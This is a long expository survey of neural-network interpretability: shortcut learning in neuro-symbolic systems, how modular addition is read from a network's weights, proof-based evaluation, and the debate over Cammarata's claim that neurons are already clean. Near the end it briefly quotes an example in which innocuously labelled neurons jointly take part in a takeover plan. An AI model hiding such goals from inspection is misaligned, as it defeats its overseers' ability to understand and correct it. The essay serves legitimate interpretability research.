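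Finding a suitable second task is difficult. For driving, the task would have to include situations where pedestrians and red lights call for different actions, and ordinary traffic data may contain few such situations.

The BEARS method is designed to reveal shortcuts rather than prevent them. It trains several networks, usually five to ten, to give the right answers while rewarding them for disagreeing about the symbols. If one network predicts a pedestrian and another a red light, the combined system assigns low confidence to both. On the task with four sums, BEARS reduced the average gap between DeepProbLog's confidence in its digit predictions and their accuracy from 69 to 37 percentage points. Training several networks takes several times as long as training one.

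Better confidence estimates also show people where their corrections would be most useful. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects that the system classified with the least confidence. After 50 requests, it recognised more than 90% of the concepts correctly. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when they chose objects at random or by the confidence of DeepProbLog alone, which was often high for wrong symbols.

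*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) proposes skipping this training. A large pretrained model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the symbols, which are then passed to an ordinary program. Systems trained for the task were still better at adding five digits (by 11 percentage points), evaluating handwritten formulas (25 points) and identifying leaves (31 points). The pretrained models were better at working out family relationships from text (39 points) and answering questions about scenes with objects (15 points). Slight noise in the images also affected them less. On the formulas, it lowered the trained system's score by 21 points and the pretrained model's by 6.

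The leaf task shows why a higher score can be misleading. Its program identifies a species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. Stein and colleagues found that the trained system had the right symbols for only 16% of the leaves that it identified correctly and the pretrained system didn't. For one leaf, it reported a finely toothed edge where the photograph seemed to show a smooth one, because the program could reach the right species only from a toothed edge. The network had learned to compensate for a program that didn't suit the photographs.

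The gaps generally narrowed as the pretrained models got larger, and these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. When a pretrained model outputs "smooth edge", the phrase probably means roughly what people mean by it, since the model learned the words from human text and images. This is some reason to trust the symbols, but they now come from a much larger network, whose workings are harder to study. Marra and colleagues similarly point out that concept bottleneck models can inherit misunderstandings from the pretrained models that supply their concept names.

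### Symbols as checkpoints

Defenders of hybrid systems can still argue that the trace is faithful to the symbolic step, which helps to locate faults. If the images show 3 and 4 but the trace begins with 2 and 3, the network misread the digits, and there is no need to check the addition.

But the trace doesn't explain why the network classified an image of a 3 as a 2, and Marra and colleagues give an example in which the trace contains no useful information. Suppose a network is given three images, and its only constraint is that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by classifying every image as 0, which makes every trace "0 + 0 = 0".

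Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, accepts that much of the computation will stay opaque and proposes placing readable symbols between the opaque steps. People must be able to understand these symbols without a separate tool, and changing one must change the computation that follows. In Yang's example, a system that handles customers' refund requests must write down the amount as an explicit value before it pays, so the company can inspect and change it.

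Yang argues that a single checkpoint, as in a concept bottleneck model, isn't enough to find out which step went wrong. He thinks making every part of a language model readable would go too far, because the model would lose the capacity it gains from superposition. He offers no experiments and lists serious obstacles. Nobody has a set of symbols broad enough for everything a language model does, and most existing hybrids follow a fixed template for one task.

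Shortcuts are a further difficulty, because a symbol with the wrong meaning can still pass the test of whether changing it changes the result. If someone changes the first digit in the trace from 2 to 3, the sum rises from 5 to 6, as it should. The test confirms that the program uses the symbol, but not that the symbol matches the image. The payment system fixes the meaning of the refund amount, since the customer receives $80 if the checkpoint contains $80. Nothing similar fixes the meaning of a checkpoint such as "the item arrived damaged", which a network fills in from the customer's photograph. The company would have to compare it with the photographs, including kinds the network didn't see in training.

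## A small network whose algorithm was read from its weights: modular addition

DeepProbLog's designers wrote its addition rule, so its network only had to learn to read digits. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had to learn the addition itself, without being given a rule or any named concepts. They then worked out from its weights how it added.

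The task was modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock the fixed number is 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Nanda and colleagues used 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

The network was a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network behind chatbots. It converted each number into a list of 128 values called an embedding. An attention step, which moves information between positions in the input, combined the two embeddings, and a layer of 512 neurons processed the result. The network then scored every possible answer and output the one with the highest score. The designers chose these parts, and training determined the values of more than 200,000 weights. The numbers were entered as arbitrary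 labels, like the codes in the rewritten version of MYCIN's rule 9, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

### Adding angles on a circle

The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. This is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. Each number n then has the angle 2πn/7, which is n sevenths of a full turn. To add 5 and 4:

1. Convert each number to the cosine and sine of its angle. For 5 these are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43.
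2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are −0.22 and 0.97, the point for 9. This is also the point for 2, because seven steps lead back to the start.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2π(5 + 4 − c)/7). A similar identity produces this from the results of step 2 and the cosine and sine for c.

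| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer wins.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, barely less than the correct answer's 1. The network widens this margin by adding up scores from several circles with different spacings. On one circle, the answer c scores cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where p is 113 and the frequency k is the number of times the numbers go round the circle. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

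### The evidence for the formula

Nanda and colleagues first looked for regular patterns in the weights using a Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a pattern into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were at all strong in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The activations of the attention step and the neurons also rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased.

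Next they compared the formula with the network's roughly 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair of inputs. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores with only one fitted coefficient for each frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the values of the expressions, accuracy didn't change.

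The removal experiments are the most convincing evidence, because a formula can fit well without describing the mechanism. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the neurons' output that carried the key frequencies made the network do worse than if it had given every answer an equal chance.

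The formula also helped explain *grokking*, a delayed jump in accuracy on new data. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the key frequencies worked on their own and found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about the 1,400th pass. The jump came when training removed the weights that had memorised individual answers.

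They could take this measurement only after analysing the finished network, so it didn't predict the jump. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes later work that treated grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. That account predicted new training effects, which experiments then confirmed.

### Opaque weights and a one-line formula

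This is a counterexample to the claim that learned weights stay opaque whatever tools people use. Nobody designed the algorithm, and it was spread over more than 200,000 numbers, yet it can be written as a one-line formula. Anyone who knows that a cosine is largest at zero can see from the formula why it gives the right answer, whereas MYCIN's tetracycline rule did not include its own justification.

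The result is much weaker evidence that people can understand networks in general. The researchers could test their formula on every possible input, which nobody can do for a network that reads text. They also knew the mathematics beforehand. A Fourier transform made the waves obvious, but someone had to think of using one, and researchers have no textbook formula for recognising sarcasm to look for in the weights. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods.

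### The clock and the pizza

A small change to the architecture can also lead a network to learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. With ordinary attention, a network usually learned the method above, which they call the clock. When they fixed the attention step to always give both numbers equal weight, the network learned another method, which they call the pizza.

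The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the circle divides into slices that correspond to answers. The score for each answer is now

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first part of the pizza formula depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and the second part is the clock formula. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, and with k = 1 the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.62 in both cases. The pizza gives 0.90 and 0.56 for 5 + 4, but only 0.22 and 0.14 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is near the centre, where the slices meet. A network can make up for this by using several circles. A pizza network got 33% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues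 kept only one of its circles, and 91% when they kept three.

The researchers attribute the difference to what each method has to compute. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with neurons that set negative sums to zero. When the researchers mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions, networks switched sharply from pizza to clock once the share of ordinary attention passed a certain level. That level was higher for wider networks.

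Many networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged their embeddings in nearly perfect circles. Some had lines or complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. A network that adds perfectly may therefore be using the clock, the pizza or an algorithm nobody has described. Knowing the architecture helps a researcher guess which, but the researcher still has to examine the trained network to find out.

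### One algorithm or several

Two later papers argue that these differences are less fundamental than they seem. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the clock, the pizza and the solutions of simpler networks as versions of one general method. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a modular sum to be split into smaller ones. For example, because 91 = 7 × 13, one can add 50 and 51 modulo 91 by working modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. The sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The only whole number from 0 to 90 with both remainders is 10, so that is the answer.

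A prime number such as 113 can't be split in this way, but the researchers argue that networks do something similar. A neuron that follows a wave of frequency 14 is active for numbers near the wave's 14 peaks, so it narrows the answer to 14 groups. Neurons with other frequencies narrow it to other groups, and the correct answer is where the groups from all the frequencies overlap. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This matches their results from training networks of one to four layers on many moduli.

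*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar idea in geometric terms. Two positions on a circle specify a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and adding their angles maps that point to a position on a circle. On this hypothesis, the architectures all compute this step, but through different intermediate values.

Evidence from inside the pizza networks also makes the distinction between clock and pizza networks less clear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in a pizza network's scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The main frequencies did follow the pizza method. But most neurons also had a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthened the correct answer exactly when the two inputs were almost opposite.

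Whether there is one algorithm or several depends partly on how much detail a description includes. The general method may be enough to explain why networks can add at all, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it takes midpoints. McCracken and colleagues can't explain why networks with trainable embeddings or extra layers use so few frequencies, and they ask whether these networks learn something that all the researchers have missed.

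### Turning an explanation into a proof

These disagreements raise the question of how to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using the explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. People who understand the mechanism should be able to prove this without checking every input, much as Gonthier replaced 20 million cases with a short general argument.

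They tried it on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. For 12, 50, 7 and 31, the output should be 50. Each network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. Attention grows about 3.4 times for each increase of one. There are nearly 17 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all, so they could compare the result with shorter proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

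| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's parts and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on a proof that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the others. The shorter proofs need even less computation but guarantee much lower accuracy. The guarantee is weaker, even though the networks are just as accurate, because the proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out.

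*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this trade-off as a way to compare explanations, since a better one should allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee or both. Gross and colleagues found some support for this, as proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy when their simplified description fitted a network more closely.

The main obstacle is that a proof has to assume that small errors in the descriptions of a network's parts add up, unless someone can show why they don't. In practice the errors may largely cancel. In one attempt, this assumption made the possible error so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't add up, which would be a serious problem for larger networks.

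Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to modular addition and found that earlier work had described what entered and left the layer of neurons, but not how the layer turned one into the other. They showed that in pizza networks the layer estimates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. This let them calculate an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every input. For the four frequencies in their main network, the limit was between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct result, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The rectangles seem to be a good explanation, but researchers can prove only a small part of what they observe, even in one of the best-studied networks.

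### Matching a network with ANDs and ORs

Another approach fits a simple logical model to a network's outputs without examining its internals. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) argue in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* that the reasoning of many kinds of trained network can be rewritten as a small number of symbolic patterns.

For a language model, they choose ten words or phrases from a prompt and hide them in every possible combination, making 1,024 versions. They record how strongly the model predicts a particular next word in each version, and fit a sum of weighted AND and OR terms to the results. For instance, if the prompt contains "not" and "good", an AND term for the pair adds its weight only when both words are visible, while an OR term adds its weight when at least one is.

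The 100 strongest of the 2,048 possible terms were enough to match the 1,024 results almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). It is less surprising that some combination of the full set matches every result, since there are twice as many terms as results. The fitting method favours solutions with few strong terms, but it couldn't have found such a good one if the outputs were too irregular. The result held for image networks and for language models with up to 14 billion weights. Some terms also recurred across images. In a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 common terms covered 83% of the strong terms for a typical image.

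This is good evidence that the outputs vary in a fairly simple way when someone hides parts of an input, but it doesn't show that the network computes ANDs and ORs. Each logical model covers one prompt or image and the chosen parts of it, so a new input needs a new model. Zhang and colleagues say that the explanation "is not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN [artificial neural network] models" and that other representations are possible.

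A simple model can match a modular addition network's scores for one input without showing which algorithm the network uses. The input contains only two numbers, so the model has four versions of it to match: both numbers visible, only the first, only the second, or neither. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, a constant and three weights (one for 5, one for 4 and one for the pair) could match the score for 2 exactly. Such a model would fit a clock network, a pizza network or a program that looks up the answer in a table of 49 sums. It would correctly show that the answer depends on both numbers, but it would contain no circle. To tell the clock from the pizza, Zhong and colleagues had to compare scores across all pairs of numbers and remove circles from the embeddings.

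## An image network retrained with a changed architecture: InceptionV1

Researchers who study image networks have no formula like the one for modular addition to look for, so they usually begin with single neurons and ask what makes each one active. For years their standard test case was InceptionV1, a network Google introduced in 2014 to classify photographs. They could label many neurons in its early layers but very few in its last ones, and took this as evidence that large networks are tangled inside.

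In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued that it was wrong. He had changed the network's architecture while keeping its size and training data the same, trained further versions of different sizes, and re-examined the original with better tools. The effects of architecture, size and tools can therefore be compared more directly here than in the other cases, although much of the evidence depends on his own judgement of what is readable.

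### One neuron for cats and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that people could find meaningful algorithms by studying the connections between neurons. Some neurons in InceptionV1 fitted this idea well, such as those that detect curves at a particular angle, but neuron 4e:55 did not. The 2023 blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the paper's description of it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". The neuron became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron.

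Olah and his co-authors also found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons. They attributed this to superposition, suggesting that the network had stored the car feature as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

If a network stores many features like this, a list of what each neuron responds to is nearly useless, because the features are grouped arbitrarily. A researcher first has to separate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder, or train a different network with sparse weights in the hope that it won't mix features.

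### When it pays to share a neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training really can produce superposition. They built a tiny network that compresses a list of features into a shorter list of hidden values and then tries to rebuild the original:

- h = Wx
- x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h the hidden values, W the weights and b a list of constants. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers invented the features, so they knew what the network should represent. Each feature was zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

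One experiment had 20 features and five hidden values, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network represented only the five most important. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network began to represent more than five, at first by giving pairs of features exactly opposite directions. A version without the max(0, …) step never represented more than five, however sparse the features were.

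The simplest case, with two equally important features and one hidden value, shows why sparsity matters. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that each feature is present, independently of the other. If the network stored only the first feature and always guessed the average for the second, its average squared error would be p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, it could store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first is present, with a value of 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network rebuilds both values perfectly. If the second is also present, with a value of 0.6, then h is only 0.2. The network rebuilds the features as 0.2 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.6. Averaged over all inputs, the error is p²/3. Sharing is therefore better when

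p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7.

The features should share the hidden value if each is present less than about 57% of the time. If each is present 5% of the time, sharing makes the error about 19 times smaller.

Most photographs don't contain a cat or a car, so it was reasonable to suspect that InceptionV1 worked similarly. But Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

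### The same size and data, a different architecture

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata now says that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He labels the essay informal and a working hypothesis. He also works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, which therefore benefits if people believe that networks are readable.

His main result is that he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer after later improvements to the architecture. When he and his colleagues first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of them. The network's size and training data did not change.

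Cammarata describes the improvements as ordinary ones that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. According to *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, the new network was a ConvNeXt, a modern image network with residual connections. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so earlier information carries forward automatically. Without one, each block has to pass on everything that later blocks will need as well as compute something new. That could explain why the last layers of the original network were so crowded, and it is roughly Cammarata's diagnosis.

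However, a ConvNeXt also differs in its filters, its activation function and how it rescales values between layers. The comparison is therefore good evidence that architecture matters, but it can't show which change made the difference. It is also closer to replacing InceptionV1 with a newer design of similar size than to fixing one fault in it.

Better tools don't seem to explain the whole difference. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, even with the newer methods for examining them. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller networks had less specific neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

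These percentages depend on what he means by "easily interpretable". The usual method is to collect the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, add an artificial image optimized to do the same, and look for what they have in common. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes two changes that Cammarata's team made. They constrained the artificial images to produce activation patterns like those of real photographs, which removed misleading details such as stray whiskers and fur. They also looked at what suppresses each neuron. Both changes make a label easier to check, but someone still has to judge whether the pictures share a single theme.

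### A V shape

Cammarata now says neuron 4e:55 responds to a V shape. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata says he noticed the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the network.

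The new examples matter more than the neatness of the idea, because a person who looks at cats and cars for long enough can usually think of something they share. The label "V shape" is more convincing because it also covers pool tables and trains, which no one would have predicted from "cats and cars", and because it implies what should turn the neuron off.

In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This makes the claim more modest. It explains what the neuron computes, but we still can't tell from this neuron alone whether the network was shown a cat.

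He also reinterprets the car and dog circuit. He now thinks the supposed dog neurons detect any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. The training set contains many more dogs than cars, so the program that made the artificial images kept drifting towards images of dogs. InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such pose neurons, according to passages from the essay that the newsletter thezvi quotes.

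Cammarata's best argument about this circuit is that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the combination of dog neurons, which matters because superposition is useful only if something can separate the features again. He also says he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

### Generalising or running out of room

Cammarata proposes *recursive generalisation* instead of superposition, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things, then to things related to those. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

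To compare the two explanations, he cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connections, so information couldn't bypass it. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons with superposition, these ten should have mixed unrelated features. Instead, they detected broader features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

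This suggests that a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead to arbitrary mixing. It doesn't contradict the toy model, though, because the features in that model are unrelated, so the network has nothing to generalise over. Real images contain both related and unrelated features, so a network might merge similar curves in one layer and still store unrelated objects together in another.

Some earlier evidence also favours superposition in the original network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers and found curve detectors that nobody had seen by examining single neurons. These detectors filled gaps in the range of angles that the known neurons covered. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. According to 高, however, Cammarata's team tried the method and got features several times broader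 than the original neurons. A sparse autoencoder's features depend on its size and sparsity penalty, so both results could be right.

Single neurons were also a poor unit for explaining AlexNet, an even older image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its most important neurons with its most important principal components, which are the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activations. The components gave more complete explanations, and participants in a user study found them more interpretable. Cammarata could accept this result, since he blames the architecture of early networks, but it shows that a network that is hard to read neuron by neuron can be easier to read through combinations of neurons.

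### More size, no more clarity

An experiment from 2023 is harder to reconcile with Cammarata's figures. Researchers showed volunteers images that activated one unit of a vision model strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. They tested nine models, and neither larger models nor larger training sets made the task easier. Volunteers did no better on any of the newer models than on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. In a later automated version of the test, more accurate models tended to have units that were harder to interpret.

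The results agree on size. Scale alone didn't help in the 2023 experiment, and Cammarata found networks legible at every size he tried, so a small network has no obvious advantage either. The results seem to conflict on architecture, since volunteers found modern networks no clearer than the old one, whereas Cammarata found a large improvement and has said that better models are easier to interpret.

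The different methods may explain part of this. The volunteers saw a few images and chose quickly, while Cammarata had years of experience, cleaner artificial images and information about each neuron's connections. He also reported on the last layer, where the original network was at its worst. But the volunteers' choices could be marked right or wrong, unlike his judgement that a neuron is "easily interpretable". Testing volunteers on the old and new versions of his last layer would give a fairer comparison than either result.

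### Counting readable neurons in language models

Cammarata extends the argument to language models. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. By its most generous measure, the project could interpret about 1.7% of them. He has now estimated the share for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, calling each a *pole*, because a neuron in such a model can do different things depending on the sign. In a preliminary audit, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

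The rise from 1.7% to 90% combines a different model, different tools and a different standard, and thezvi rightly objects to reading it as a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a better comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, sampled 500 of its 307,200 neurons at random, and now thinks about 70% of them have one main meaning. The network is the same, and chance can't explain the increase, because a random sample of 500 would normally be within about four percentage points of the true figure. The increase must therefore come from better tools or a looser standard.

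The standard makes a large difference. In a note on the audit, Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. Whether it has a single function depends on how weak an activation must be before a researcher ignores it. He also found that some of its apparently unrelated activations came before the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

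Another of his examples is a neuron that responded to words beginning with "pr", some Bengali text and some strings in web addresses that looked meaningless. The strings were in Base64, a code that turns "pro" into "cHJv". When he decoded them and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. A person comparing the raw texts would almost certainly have called this neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata's team also tested whether explanations could predict which texts activate a neuron. One AI agent studied a neuron and described what the neuron responds to. A second agent, which saw only the description, wrote new texts that should activate the neuron and similar ones that shouldn't. DeepTech深科技 reports results for 200 randomly chosen neurons. Among the explanations that the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of those that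 shouldn't.

This test is more demanding than finding a theme in a list of examples, but it mainly shows that the neuron responds to the thing described. If the *Titanic* neuron also responded to something entirely different, texts about the *Titanic* would still activate it, and the second agent would have no reason to try anything else.

### What a neuron contributes

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They conclude that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. The team, which includes Cammarata, also works at Goodfire. They group the circuits around each neuron into one or more "modes". For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

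Researchers at Anthropic reached a partly similar conclusion by looking at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John".

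In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs, which is exactly the pattern the toy model predicts, since features share a neuron when they rarely occur together. The finding is reassuring for someone interpreting a single answer, but it is weaker evidence against superposition.

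### A smaller share of a larger number

Even if every neuron had a clear label, people would still need to know how many labels to read. Tigges and colleagues measured this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. They kept only the most active neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. When they kept 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8%), the loss rose by only 2.9%.

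inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, the researchers found how many neurons they had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which don't divide their neurons into experts.

| Family | Size of models | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
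|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families, and in Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold, to 286,000. At ten seconds a label, a person would need about 20 working weeks to read the labels for one token. The 200-terabyte proof presented the same difficulty, since each step was clear but there were too many of them.

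The comparison may be slightly unfair to large models because they usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute change and a stricter limit. A person also doesn't always need every neuron that affects a prediction, since a question about one word in an answer may involve only a few. Still, the result separates two meanings of "clean". Larger models use their neurons more selectively, but more neurons affect each prediction.

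The researchers raise a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, sorts the tokens before they reach any expert neuron, so a neuron can look selective because it receives only similar tokens. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers haven't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. They found that this model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when they count an always-on expert that the original measurement left untouched.

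None of these measurements tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. The same researchers have announced a labelling study to test it.

### What a list of labels leaves out

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

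Cammarata accepts in the essay that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one thing, and he says he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more. If their meanings are related, the neuron is useful to study however many there are, but a researcher would learn almost nothing from an arbitrary mixture.

This reply depends on having a good test for whether things are related. 高 illustrates recursive generalisation with a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. If a chain of small steps like this makes dogs and broccoli related, almost anything could count as related. Watching a neuron during training could help, because generalisation should add meanings in an order that makes sense. Cammarata says this holds everywhere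 he has looked, but other people need to check it on neurons he didn't choose.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

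Cammarata concedes some of what Potts says by using the label "working hypothesis". But he has put the retrained image network online, where anyone can examine its neurons and disagree with him. Potts's objection is stronger for the language models, where the audit is preliminary.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Knowing that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* doesn't explain how the model combines that neuron with thousands of others to answer a question about shipping law. In Lipton's terms, labels would make a network more decomposable (each part would have a meaning) but not simulatable. Cammarata's answer is that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network might be easier than understanding one chosen part. He calls it highly speculative that this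 could be most of what interpretability needs.

Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a harmless label and still take part in a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. His reasoning is sound, because a complete list of labels for single neurons doesn't describe what pairs or larger groups do, and even a thousand neurons have nearly half a million pairs.

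Researchers have begun to look for such groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search across ten million prompts for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group of six neurons makes the model more likely to choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing these six neurons changed its predictions a great deal, but removing all the other neurons in the same six layers, except four that are always active, left the predictions nearly the same.

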